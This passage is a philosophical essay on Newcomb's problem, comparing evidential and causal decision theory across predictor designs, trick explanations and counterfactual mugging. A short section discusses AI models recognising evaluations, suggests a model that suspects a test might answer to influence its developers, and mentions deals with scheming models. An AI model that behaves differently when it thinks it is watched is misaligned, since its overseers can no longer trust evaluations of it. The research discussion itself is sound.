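The predictor is right about 600 of the 1,000 one-boxers and 600 of the 1,000 two-boxers. One-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000, as EDT calculates. But a player from Easton who knows the predictor's method knows that her box is full. She gets $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,001,000 if she takes both, so EDT recommends taking both. EDT gives the same recommendation to a player from Weston who knows that her box is empty. The accuracy figures for one-boxers and two-boxers are correct, but neither applies to a player who knows how the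 predictor uses her hometown.

She needs to know both how he predicts and what most people in her town do. Suppose she knows that he predicts whatever most of them do, but she thinks either majority equally likely. Her own choice is then a sample of one from her town. If she takes one box, the probability that most of her neighbours do so, and therefore that the opaque box is full, rises to 60 percent. If she takes both, the probability that the box is full falls to 40 percent. One-boxing is again worth $600,000 to her and two-boxing $401,000, although the predictor has done the same thing as before.

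Bermúdez's argument is therefore convincing when a predictor applies a simple rule to a few public facts, but much less so when the predictor is a friend. The friend may have noticed a frown that the player doesn't know she makes, and he may not be able to say why he expected her to take one box. Information that nobody can state is hardly "readily available". She could ask him what he predicted, but if he told her, she would no longer be facing Newcomb's problem, in which the player chooses without knowing the prediction.

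He could answer that an ideal player would know herself better than any friend does. In his view, a player is in Newcomb's predicament only if she can see that the two theories conflict, which requires her to know her own probabilities and values. Schwarz rejects a similar assumption that he finds in Ahmed. To follow EDT, a person has to choose the option with the highest expected value given her actual beliefs and desires. She doesn't have to know what they are, just as someone can catch a ball without knowing the equations for its flight. And even if she knew her values completely, she wouldn't know from them how a long deliberation will end, though a good friend may be able to guess.

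Joyce defines a Newcomb problem by five conditions, the first of which Gallow quotes. Under this condition, each option has a matching type of brain state, and the player is certain that she will take an option if and only if she was in the matching state at an earlier time. Under the second, she believes that the prediction is correlated with that state. If her predictor is right only 60 percent of the time, she must attribute his mistakes to misreading her brain, since she is certain that her act matches her earlier state.

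Joyce's five conditions together guarantee that EDT and CDT disagree, so they have to exclude the predictor who relies on home towns. The second condition seems to do this. The prediction is correlated with players' brain states across both towns, but not among people from Easton, because the predictor does the same thing for all of them. A player who knows his method will therefore not believe in any correlation that applies to her. Adopting this definition doesn't by itself answer Bermúdez, who can still ask whether an informed player's situation would ever satisfy it. To show that one could, a defender has to find a predictor who reads the player's earlier state at least a little better than she can.

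Such predictors may be uncommon. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* argues that cases where the theories disagree are rare, and that people can often deal with them by changing some other part of the problem instead of deciding which theory is right. That is good advice for voters and job candidates, but a rare case can still test a theory.

### Choices that nobody could have predicted

Another response to the predictor's record is to question whether it covers real choices at all. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, defends Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour's 1994 proposal to treat a player's options as interventions. An intervention settles how many boxes she takes, and nothing else in the story causes it, not even her character or the brain state that the predictor scanned. It therefore shares no cause with the prediction, so by a standard principle about causes and correlations, the two should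 be statistically independent. The million is then equally likely whether she intervenes to take one box or both, and even EDT's formula favours taking both by $1,000.

A predictor who is right 60 percent of the time fits this picture. Suppose he perfectly foresees the choices of a fifth of players. The other four fifths intervene, and he is right about half of them by luck. His overall accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. A player who can't tell which group she belongs to values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. If she considers only the possibility that she is intervening, and thinks the box equally likely to be full or empty, she values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000.

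Stern admits that the player has no particular reason to think she is intervening. His two-boxer replies that the rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention. On this view, the player should ignore the possibility that she is one of the predictable players and choose as though she were not.

Stern's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026) explains why Meek and Glymour's idea needs repair. Two forecasters agree that rain in New Orleans has no connection with bad air in Shanghai. One puts the chance of each at 80 percent and the other at 40 percent, and you know that one of them is right but not which. If you trust them equally, you think bad air is 60 percent likely. If you then see rain in New Orleans, you have reason to trust the first forecaster more, and your probability of bad air in Shanghai rises to about 67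 percent. So one event can be evidence of another even if the two are causally unconnected and are statistically independent according to every forecast you take seriously.

An intervention could give a player evidence about the box in the same way if she were unsure of the underlying chances. Stern therefore requires that someone making a genuine choice be certain of her chance of taking each option, which is enough for Newcomb's problem. He considers a stronger requirement, that every option have the same chance, for choices made with foreknowledge of their effects. For example, a pregnant woman may already know from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Smoking would then be evidence that the low weight is caused by smoking and not by a more dangerous genetic condition, even if her decision to smoke is an intervention.

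Gallow objects that Stern has not shown that the dispute between CDT and EDT is about the nature of choice. A follower of CDT takes both boxes whether or not anyone can predict her, so only a follower of EDT needs to settle the question. Schwarz raises a different problem. Random electrical fluctuations in the brain might sometimes determine how many boxes a person takes. These fluctuations would count as interventions in the technical sense, but she doesn't control them, and they don't depend on what she believes or wants. It would be strange to evaluate her options by asking what would follow if a fluctuation determined how many boxes she took.

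The stronger requirement is also hard to accept when applied to people with settled views. A philosopher who has defended two-boxing for thirty years is very likely to take both boxes, and by that standard she isn't making a genuine choice. Stern acknowledges that the requirement may be too strict, and says that anyone who rejects his conditions could start an argument against CDT from them. The conditions concern what counts as choosing, so they would leave Newcomb's problem coherent, but EDT would no longer recommend taking only one box.

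### Brain signals and a memory pill

Slezak's suggestion that a computer could fill the box by reading electrodes on the player's scalp goes back to an experiment that the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet published in 1983. People flexed a hand whenever they felt like it while watching a spot move round a clock, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge (University of Notre Dame, *Am I free?*). An electrical signal called the readiness potential appeared about one second before the movement (Neuroskeptic, 2019, *The Ghost of Libet Returns*). It also came before the reported urge, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this result as apparently robust.

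Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, calls his own experiment "easily realizable" and believes that it supports his view that the problem is a disguised paradox. Libet's result is not enough to establish this. Libet's subjects had only one thing to do, so the signal was evidence that they were about to move, but a predictor needs to know which of two things a player will do. Researchers also usually find the signal by averaging many recordings after the movements have happened, whereas a computer filling a box has to predict a single choice in advance. A review that Roskies co-wrote argues that newer computer models of the readiness potential mean we should reassess what it shows about the will.

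The timing also causes a philosophical difficulty. If the signal is part of her deciding, the player has begun to choose before the computer acts, and her choice helps to cause what is in the box. CDT would then also recommend taking one box, and the case would no longer separate the theories. If the signal is only an early leaning that she might still overrule, the theories can disagree. Slezak's design therefore needs a signal that predicts her decision but is not part of it.

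A 2008 brain-scanning study by Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues comes closer. Volunteers pressed a left or a right button whenever they wished. The researchers used brain activity to predict which button a volunteer would press, with about 60 percent accuracy, up to seven seconds before the volunteer reported having decided. Gallow's evil genius is equally accurate, and seven seconds would give an experimenter time to fill the box in a Newcomb case.

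However, the volunteers had no reason to prefer either button, while a player in front of the boxes has money at stake and arguments on both sides. A scanner that can detect an arbitrary choice may not be able to detect one reached by weighing arguments. Bermúdez would also want to know how much of the 60 percent came from things the volunteers knew. People who try to press buttons at random tend to switch sides too often, so a volunteer's memory of her previous press gives her a clue to the next one.

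Schwarz proposes a set-up without brain scans. You swallow a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes, and then someone offers you a transparent box containing $10 and an opaque box containing either nothing or $1,000, with the winnings going to your favourite charity. He says that you took the same pill and faced the same choice yesterday, and that he put $1,000 in the opaque box today if you took only that box then, but left it empty if you took both. Schwarz suggests that an experimenter could hire actors to convince people of this, or could actually run the choice on two consecutive days if a suitable pill exists.

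If people repeat their choice 60 percent of the time, whichever it was, EDT values one-boxing at $600 and two-boxing at $410. The method suits someone who has not made up her mind. A convinced two-boxer can work out that she took both boxes yesterday, so she learns nothing new from today's choice. An undecided person can't work out what she chose yesterday, and the pill stops her from remembering it, so she doesn't know what is in the box.

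### A predictor with a copy of the player

An experimenter can predict a computer program's choice without a pill. He can save the program, run it in front of two imaginary boxes, note what it does, and restore it before the real choice. If the program uses no random numbers and receives the same input both times, it will make the same choice both times. His accuracy doesn't depend on statistics about other players, and it can't drop to 60 percent unless something differs between the runs.

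Bermúdez's argument doesn't apply here either. A program can know that someone has run a copy of it, and have access to its own code, without knowing what the copy chose. It may have to finish its own calculation to find out. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, like EDT, recommends that the program take only one box.

A copy may change CDT's answer too. If the two runs are exactly alike, the program can't tell whether it is making the real choice or is the test run. Let *s* be its probability of being the test run, and suppose it cares only about the money it wins in the real choice. If it is the test run, taking one box causes the experimenter to add $1,000,000. If it is making the real choice, taking one box costs it $1,000. CDT then recommends one box whenever

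*s* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000,

which holds for any *s* above 1/1,001. To keep the theories apart, the storyteller has to give the program some way of knowing that it is not the test run, or have the experimenter predict it without running it.

Whether the experimenter's copy of the program draws the same random numbers matters even more. Suppose the program takes one box with probability 0.9 and the copy draws its own random numbers. The two runs then match 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But the copy takes one box 90 percent of the time whatever the program does, so given these probabilities, the program's choice is no evidence about the copy's. The expected value of one-boxing is $900,000 and that of two-boxing is $901,000, so EDT recommends two-boxing, even though this predictor is far more accurate than Gallow's evil genius. If the copy draws the same random numbers,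 the runs always match and EDT recommends one-boxing.

The same distinction determines what a program learns by trial and error. Suppose a program plays repeatedly, keeps an average of what each option has paid, and gradually shifts towards the option with the higher average. If a copy with fresh random numbers decides whether to fill the box, two-boxing pays $1,000 more on average whatever the program's current probabilities are. The program shifts towards two-boxing, the copy shifts with it, and the program ends up with about $1,000 a game. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell et al., 2021) proves more generally that a program that learns the values of its actions can settle on a way of choosing only if it would have no reason to switch while the predictor expects it to choose that way. This condition is close to Jeffrey's test of ratifiability. If the program and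 its copy share their random numbers, the program instead finds that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it learns to take one box.

### Accuracy given what the player knows

The accuracy that matters is therefore conditional on the option the player takes and on everything else she knows when she takes it. Let *K* be everything she knows, *M* the million's being in the box, *m* the hidden prize and *n* the visible one. EDT recommends one-boxing exactly when

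P(*M* | one box and *K*) − P(*M* | both boxes and *K*) > *n*/*m*.

With the usual prizes, the right-hand side is 0.001. For a player who knows only the record of Gallow's evil genius, the difference is 0.2. The other predictor's record is just as good, but the difference is zero for a player from Easton who knows how that predictor uses home towns.

Even a small difference is enough for EDT to recommend one box. Suppose the man who uses home towns also looks at each player's face and occasionally changes his mind. Among people from Easton, he now fills the box for 95.1 percent of those who take it alone and 94.9 percent of those who take both. One-boxing is worth $951,000 to a player from Easton and two-boxing $950,000, so EDT recommends one box again. Bermúdez would have to show that the player can find out almost everything the predictor saw in her face. His task is easier in everyday cases,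 because the temptation is often a much larger share of what is at stake. If the visible prize were a tenth of the hidden one, EDT would recommend one box only if the two rates, given what the player already knows, differed by more than ten percentage points.

To check whether a particular predictor meets this standard, an experimenter could tell all the players what the predictor knew about them and how the predictor used it, let them choose, and then count the correct predictions separately for each choice among players with the same information. If the predictor is still right about 60 percent of one-boxers and 60 percent of two-boxers within each group, the case is still a Newcomb problem, with a predictor of ordinary human skill. If the box was full equally often for both choices within each group, EDT and CDT both recommend taking the extra $1,000.

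## A stranger with a perfect record

A stranger stops you beside two boxes and says that he filled them an hour ago, after predicting which you would take. He shows you a film of his last thousand games. Every player who took only the opaque box found $1,000,000 in it, and every player who took both found the opaque one empty. You don't know how he makes his predictions, you can't question the earlier players, and you have to choose now.

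To be in Newcomb's problem, you must be almost certain both that the contents of the box will match your choice and that your choice has no effect on them. The film is good evidence for the first belief, but critics who say nobody could rationally believe the story doubt that you could have equally good evidence for the second.

### Ways to get a thousand right

Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, considers what could explain such a record. The player knows that the "seer" has been right about everyone so far, but the best choice depends on why the seer has been right.

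| Explanation of the record | Does your choice affect the box? | Choice it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The million is always there, and a hidden trapdoor removes it if you take both boxes | Yes | One box |
| Your choice causes the earlier prediction | Yes, backwards in time | One box |
| You play repeatedly, and the seer bases each prediction on your last choice | Yes, in the next game | One box |
| The seer hypnotises players into making the choice that fits what he put in the box | No | Both boxes, if you were able to take them |
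| The seer has an infallible psychology, and your character fixes your choice | No | None, because advice comes too late |
| The seer uses hypnosis or psychology that a player can occasionally defeat | No | Both boxes |
| The seer has been lucky | No | Both boxes |

If the seer can be fooled, Mackie advises the player to develop a deceptive character. The player should look like someone who takes only the closed box, perhaps even intend to take only that box, and then change their mind at the last minute. In a series of games, the player would have to seem reformed before each game and give in to temptation every time.

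In the intended case, the player is free to choose, her choice doesn't affect what is in the box, and the seer's success is no accident and extends to her. Each explanation in the table gives up at least one of these conditions. Mackie concluded that the intended situation is impossible, "not merely of a kind that we are most unlikely to encounter".

That conclusion is too strong. The row about infallible psychology depends on the assumption that if your character determines your choice, your reasoning makes no difference to it. The experimenter who runs a copy of a computer program is a counterexample, because he predicts the program's choice by running the same reasoning that produces it. Mackie's list is more damaging to the stranger, who offers a record but no mechanism, since a trapdoor would explain the film just as well.

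Some writers have taken the more exotic explanations seriously. According to Slezak, Fred Alan Wolf proposed in 1981 that the million is both in the box and not in it until you choose, like Schrödinger's cat. In 1998, J. H. Schmidt told a story about tiny creatures whose science is millennia ahead of ours, and claimed that the story realised Newcomb's problem through backward causation. Slezak calls the first proposal absurd and thinks the second produces only an impression of affecting the past. A trapdoor is far easier to believe in than either proposal, even without ruling them out.

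A record can also look perfect because nobody shows you the failures. In *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, John Q (2016) would bet at a million to one that Newcomb's being doesn't exist, and a reader replied with a way to stage the game without one. The organiser puts a few thousand volunteers in separate rooms for practice rounds and sends home anyone whose choice doesn't match the prediction. If the predictions come from tossing a coin, about one volunteer in 1,024 will see ten correct predictions in a row. She then plays for real against a predictor with no skill. To produce a thousand correct predictions this way, the organiser would need about 10³⁰¹ volunteers, so the stranger must have done something else, such as hiring actors for his film.

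### What the record can't distinguish

Suppose you consider only two explanations. Either the stranger makes honest predictions, or he uses a trick that changes the contents after you choose. Before you watch the film, you think the trick is a million times likelier, because conjurors are common and you have never heard of anyone who can predict strangers without fail. Bayes' rule tells you how to revise those odds:

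odds of a trick after the film = odds before × P(film | trick) / P(film | honest prediction).

A trick that always works makes a perfect record certain, and so does an honest predictor who is always right. The ratio is then 1, and the odds remain a million to one. Another ten thousand successes would leave them there too. If the honest predictor would sometimes make mistakes, a perfect record makes the trick even likelier:

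| Accuracy of an honest predictor | Chance of 1,000 correct predictions | Odds of a trick after the film |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 million to 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 | 2.7 million to 1 |
| 99% | 0.00004 | 23 billion to 1 |

The physicist E. T. Jaynes made a similar argument about experiments that seemed to show that a Mrs Stewart had extrasensory perception. If you start out thinking deception is more likely than telepathy, then the less likely her results would be by chance, the more confident you should become that somebody is deceiving you.

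The film gives you reason to expect that the box will match your choice. After a thousand successes in a thousand trials, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for predicting from past cases, puts the probability of another success at 1,001/1,002. A follower of EDT can therefore take one box without working out how the stranger does it, because the box matches the choice whether he predicts or cheats.

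A follower of CDT needs to know more. If the stranger has a trapdoor, taking one box causes you to get the million.

### One chance in a thousand

Let *c* be the probability that your choice determines what is in the box, so that you find the million if you take one box and nothing there if you take both. Let *p* be the probability that the million is there if the contents are already fixed. CDT values the two options as follows:

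one box: 1,000,000*c* + (1 − *c*) × 1,000,000*p*

both boxes: 1,000*c* + (1 − *c*) × (1,000,000*p* + 1,000)

The terms containing *p* cancel, and one-boxing is ahead by 1,000,000*c* − 1,000. CDT therefore recommends one box whenever *c* is above 0.001. If the odds are a million to one in favour of the trick, one-boxing is ahead by almost $999,000, and both theories recommend it.

The trapdoor doesn't have to be the likeliest explanation for CDT to recommend one box. If you are 99 percent sure that the film is a fake and that the box is empty whatever you do, and you give the remaining 1 percent to a trapdoor, taking one box still has the higher expected payoff, by $9,000. John Q would take both boxes if Newcomb's being appeared, and "hope for the best", but someone who puts the odds against such a being at a million to one has an excellent reason to look for the trick first. Another reader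 reasoned that the likeliest trick is one that changes the contents after the choice, so he would take one box if he needed the money.

To make CDT recommend both boxes, the stranger has to give you evidence that a trickster would find hard to produce. He might let you take the box apart, or seal it and leave it with your own lawyer. Suppose an honest stranger passes every such check and a trickster has a one in a hundred chance of passing each one. If the odds start at a million to one in favor of a trick, three checks bring them down to even. A fourth brings the probability of a trick down to about 1 percent, which is still ten times the threshold. CDT recommends both boxes only after a fifth. This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but someone who can fool your lawyer may be able to fool your locksmith too.

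Phyllis McKay argued in 2004 that followers of CDT can get rich in Newcomb's problem for much this reason. In passages that Slezak quotes, she says the predictor's success is so extraordinary that it undermines your belief that your choice has no causal influence. You might come to suspect "some very cleverly arranged cheating", or doubt that the predictor has really finished acting. A causal decision theorist who suspects either takes one box without giving up her theory.

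Slezak objects that McKay is "not at liberty to re-tell the story" in a way that removes the puzzle. He thinks the puzzle depends on a link between choice and box that nobody can explain, so looking for an explanation misses the point. He accepts that in real life we would be desperate to find one. He develops Jeffrey's comparison with Escher's staircase, and mentions that Richard Gregory built an apparently impossible triangle as a real object. Anyone who came across it should infer that it is an ordinary object that looks impossible from one angle, and McKay says the player should make the same kind of inference.

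McKay and Slezak are answering different questions. McKay is right about a player who has to form her beliefs from the record, because the record can't show that her choice has no influence. But Slezak is right that Nozick stipulates that her choice has no influence, so a player who doubts this isn't in the case Nozick described.

### Saying "Click!"

Even a player who has ruled out trapdoors may not be entitled to put *c* at zero. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, start from Michael Dummett's 1954 example. A man finds that if he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill. This continues for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it, even though the letter is already in the envelope. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb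 problem in which saying nothing saves tuppence whatever is in the envelope.

In 1954 Dummett called the connection between the word and the envelope "quasi-causation", but by 1964 he called it backward causation. If the later name is right, CDT itself recommends paying the tuppence. Price and Liu argue that followers of CDT then face a dilemma. If they define causes without mentioning rational choice, for instance by requiring that causes never come after their effects, they must explain why a rational person should always respect that definition, even when ignoring it reliably keeps the bills away. If they instead define causes as the things it is rational to use as means, they must know whether saying "Click!" is rational before they can say whether it is a cause, so they can't use CDT to decide whether to say it.

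The argument challenges followers of CDT, but they can accept the first option and answer that the point of acting is to make a difference to what happens. They can also exclude doubts about the word "cause" from *c*. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the box has a trapdoor gives you a reason to leave the $1,000, because it is a chance that taking both boxes will lose you the million. A similar chance that philosophers should call some correlations causal doesn't obviously give you the same reason.

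The man in Dummett's example also investigates for months and finds no alternative explanation, a condition that the stranger's film doesn't meet. Someone who hears about the envelopes for the first time should suspect the postman.

### Accepting the story

Defenders of Newcomb's problem can grant all this and reply that decision theory isn't about how to form beliefs. EDT and CDT take the agent's probabilities as given, and we can ask what she should do given those probabilities even if she was foolish to adopt them. A man who believes for no good reason that the lift is broken should still take the stairs. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* defends this view. Schwarz doesn't think it matters how easily Newcomb problems arise, provided we clearly understand what they would involve.

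He also thinks that a person could reasonably come to believe that someone had predicted her choice. He expects that many people in his memory-pill experiment would be more than 80 percent confident that the experimenter was telling the truth. But that may not be enough confidence for the theories to recommend different choices. With $10 in one box and up to $1,000 in the other, CDT recommends one box once *c* is above 0.01. If a participant is 80 percent sure, and she assigns more than a twentieth of the remaining 20 percent to the possibility that today's choice determines today's contents, both theories recommend one box. The experimenter needs to remove that doubt, which he could do by letting her lock up the opaque box before she swallows the pill.

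A more radical objection is that nobody can have the required belief, however strong the evidence. Horgan says his player knows she will very probably act as predicted, and that this knowledge doesn't depend on any evidence about which act she will perform. A critic can reply that she could know this only by knowing both the act and the prediction, or by knowing of a mechanism linking them. She has no choice to make if the mechanism bypasses her deliberation, and if her deliberation is effective, she can't be sure the link will hold.

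But you can know that two things match without knowing what either is. If a reliable clerk has put copies of the same letter into two envelopes, you can be confident before opening them that their contents match. A mechanism can also work through a player's deliberation, as when someone has run a copy of her reasoning. So the belief is possible, but it needs evidence about the mechanism as well as a record of success.

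Craig reports a different complaint about stipulation from Richmond Campbell. Horgan had stipulated that almost everyone who took one box got the million and almost everyone who took both did not. Campbell objected that once a writer adds this much structure, intuitions about the case can no longer support a principle of choice, because the reader just applies the principle she already holds. Craig answers that Nozick's original story included these facts. This settles whether Horgan changed the story, but not whether intuitions about it can support a principle of choice.

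### Do readers leave their suspicions behind?

People who defend stipulation sometimes compare it to the frictionless pulleys in school physics. The comparison works for the formulas, which can take any probabilities, but less well for intuitions. A physics student who ignores friction usually leaves out something small, whereas a reader who ignores the possibility of a trick leaves out the most likely explanation of what she has read. She also has to ignore it almost completely, because with the usual prizes, even a reader who follows CDT should take one box if she gives a 0.2 percent chance to a trapdoor and is otherwise convinced that the contents are fixed. In that case, her feeling that she should leave the $1,000 is no evidence for EDT.

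Horgan's most vivid example has the same weakness. You are a hungry prisoner who will die tomorrow. One box holds a delicious meal, and the other holds a note that will set you free if the being foresaw that you would take only that box. Horgan suspects that most two-boxers would reluctantly take one box. They might, but if you value staying alive a million times as much as the meal, CDT recommends taking one box if there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that your choice affects the note. Horgan stipulates that you are certain the prediction is correct, but you would also have to remain certain about how it came to be correct, even when facing death.

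Experiments show that people respond to a prediction, but also that some give up money for other reasons. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), experimenters let people take either a box alone or the box and a guaranteed dollar. They told some people that an AI system had predicted their choice and would determine the box's contents, and told the rest that a random wheel would determine them. In the first group, 41 of 100 gave up the dollar, compared with 26 of 100 in the second.

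With a random wheel, EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend taking the dollar, so those 26 people were either confused or had some other motive, possibly distrust of the experimenters. Only the difference of 15 percentage points can be due to the prediction. In a later study with stories about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and a freelancing platform, people made the one-box choice in 10.6 percent of cases without a predictor, 26.7 percent with an AI predictor and 36.6 percent with a human expert. These figures don't show whether people thought their choice was evidence about the contents or suspected that it could change them.

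Philosophers disagree about an older experiment for the same reason. In 1992 Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people who had just answered questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas that a computer program had analysed their answers and predicted their choice between the boxes. Schwarz thinks these people may have reasonably believed this, while Ahmed disagrees. Neal thinks they did believe it but without good grounds. Neal requires that participants be rationally convinced, even after they have chosen, that the advertised accuracy applies to them in particular. Neal thinks the report gives too little information to tell whether they were.

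A writer can make the test less sensitive to suspicion by changing the prizes. Mackie reduced the million to $10,000 because he thought it hard to say whether a million dollars would be "a blessing or a curse". His change also raises the threshold for *c* from 0.001 to 0.1, so a follower of CDT who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a trapdoor takes both boxes. Making the visible prize half the hidden one raises the threshold to 0.5, and EDT still recommends one box if the predictor is accurate enough. People who give the same answer with these prizes are much less likely to be answering out of suspicion.

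### When the chooser is an AI model

An AI model that reads about a predictor may have even less evidence than someone who has watched the stranger's film. It usually can't inspect the boxes, and whoever described the predictor may have written everything else the model can see. Developers often put models in invented situations to find out how they behave, so a model has good reason to suspect that it is being tested.

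Models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked them which came from tests and which from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that thinks Newcomb's problem is a test may conclude that the money doesn't exist and that its answer affects only what the developers do next. Under CDT, it should then give whichever answer has the best effect on the developers, so its choice of one box would be weak evidence of which theory it follows.

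The same doubt affects promises. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus compensation if it objected openly to training it disagreed with, instead of pretending to go along, and they kept their side of the deal. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris discussed such deals the same year in *Making deals with early schemers*, including how hard it is to make an offer credible to a model whose developers can easily deceive it. A history of kept promises helps only if the model can tell a real history from an invented one. Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs*, also from 2025, suggests that a company reserve a special phrase for statements it guarantees to be true. The phrase is useful only if a deceiver would have trouble producing it.

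A person or a model can disbelieve the stranger and still work out what to do if he is telling the truth. If the contents are certainly fixed and the prediction is almost certainly right, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, as in Nozick's version. The case therefore works as a conditional question, but it fails to separate the theories if the question is what a reasonable person should do based on a thousand filmed successes, because on that evidence a follower of CDT should take one box too.

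## A second predictor who rewards the opposite choice

Someone who believes everything a predictor tells her may still be unable to say which choice is better, because her choice could also matter to a predictor she never meets. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case that raises this problem. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega explains this, tells you that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money. You had never heard of the game before, and you will never meet Omega again.

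Paying now costs you $100 and gets you nothing. But you can also judge the policy you were following, where a policy is a rule for what you would do in each situation you might meet. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Nesov asks whether you should pay even though you had no chance to commit yourself in advance.

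### Nomega

A reader replied to Nesov by inventing No-mega, which other forum members usually call Nomega. It is as honest and reliable as Omega, and it asks you for nothing. It works out what you would have done if Omega had asked you for $100 and you had never met Nomega. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

Let *p* be the probability that you are in Omega's game, and *q* the probability that you meet Nomega instead.

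| Situation | Probability | You would pay Omega | You would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega's coin lands heads | *p*/2 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega's coin lands tails | *p*/2 | −$100 | $0 |
| You meet Nomega | *q* | $0 | $10,000 |

A policy of paying is worth 4,950*p* and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*q*, so paying is the better policy only if *q*/*p* is below 0.495. If Nomega is half as likely as Omega, refusing is slightly better.

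Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so it doesn't help to say that both beings are absurdly improbable. If you give Omega one chance in a billion and Nomega one in two billion, refusing still has the higher expected payoff. The reader also imagined a magic box that is certain to release one of the two beings, with Nomega's probability written on the lid. With these prizes, you should be someone who pays if the number is below 4,950/14,950, or about 33 percent. Another reader worked through this example and concluded that the usual explanations of why you should pay are "incomplete and misleading", since the answer depends on that number.

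The best policy also depends on the size of the second predictor's prize, which has no agreed value. In a later comment on Nesov's post, a being scans your brain, empties your bank account if you have committed yourself to paying Omega, and gives you $1 million if you haven't. Even if your account is already empty, refusing to pay Omega is the better policy if this being is at least about 1/200 as likely as Omega.

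Nomega also weakens a popular argument for paying. Suppose Omega walks up to you a moment from now and says it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would certainly wish you were someone who pays. But you can just as easily imagine Nomega walking up and saying it would have given you $10,000 if you had been someone who refuses. You can't avoid both regrets, so the choice depends on which is more likely.

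Two forum members devised a version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which paying looks more attractive. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. People who would pay either way finish $9,900 ahead on both heads and tails, which answers the complaint that the benefit goes to someone in a world that never existed. This version raises the critical ratio from 0.495 to 0.99, but it doesn't rule out Nomega.

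### Pascal's many gods

The objection resembles an old reply to Blaise Pascal, who argued that you should wager on God's existence because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The reply is that the wager is incomplete because it considers only the Christian God. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* says that many people think this reply decisive, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* says that Diderot made it. Some defenders answer that if all the sources of infinite reward are gods, you should still believe in one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* gives two counterexamples, a "supreme pleasure machine" that rewards people whatever they believe and the "perverse master" that Martin described in 1983, who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

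The Nomega objection is much like the perverse master objection to Pascal's wager, except that the rewards are finite. Infinite rewards make the relative likelihood of the gods hard to use, because any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. A god you think a million times less likely than Pascal's therefore seems to offer just as much. Omega and Nomega offer finite sums, so the ratio of *q* to *p* determines which policy is better. The possibility of many gods may defeat Pascal's argument altogether, while Nomega only shows that the description of the test case has left out this ratio.

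The perverse master also differs from Nomega in that he rewards people for not backing *him*, while Nomega rewards you for refusing Omega. Nomega can therefore exist without making anything Omega told you false. The perverse master's closest counterpart would be an Omega that lies about its rule and secretly pays people who refuse, which Nesov excludes by making Omega honest.

### "But I have met Omega"

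The obvious reply is that you have met Omega and not Nomega, so Nomega should have little bearing on your choice. One of Nesov's readers argued that once Omega appears, its probability is about 1, while Nomega's is still close to zero.

For an agent who judges her options by everything she now knows, this disposes of Nomega. Unfortunately it also disposes of the reason to pay, because she knows that the coin landed tails. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, accordingly say that EDT and CDT both refuse Omega. The theory they describe as paying is updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent's prior consists of the probabilities she assigns to possible situations before she has evidence about which one she is in. In the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once, she follows the policy *π* with the highest value of

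E*ₚᵣᵢₒᵣ*(utility | she follows *π*),

and she goes on using her prior in this formula whatever she observes.

What she should do therefore depends on which of her discoveries she takes into account when she evaluates the policies:

| She takes into account | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega's arrival and the coin | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Omega's arrival but not the coin | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
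| Neither | 4,950*p* | 10,000*q* | Pay only if *q*/*p* is below 0.495 |

The usual argument for paying uses the middle row, in which the agent takes account of meeting Omega but not of how the coin landed. A forum post, *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, asks what justifies using one fact and ignoring the other. If the agent must ignore both, she has to go back to the prior she had before she learned anything, in which Nomega may be as likely as Omega.

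UDT lets an agent respond to what she sees, so it is no objection that an agent who ignored her observations could hardly cross a road. Suppose a sign will offer her $5 for pressing one of two buttons, with a 75 percent chance that it names the red button and a 25 percent chance that it names the green one. If she sees the green offer, she presses green, although red was likelier to pay before she looked. Her best policy is to press whichever button the sign names, and what she does on seeing the green offer doesn't affect what she gets when the offer is red. Nomega's case is different because what she would do on meeting Omega affects what she gets in a world where Omega never turns up. There, Nomega pays her according to the answer she would have given Omega.

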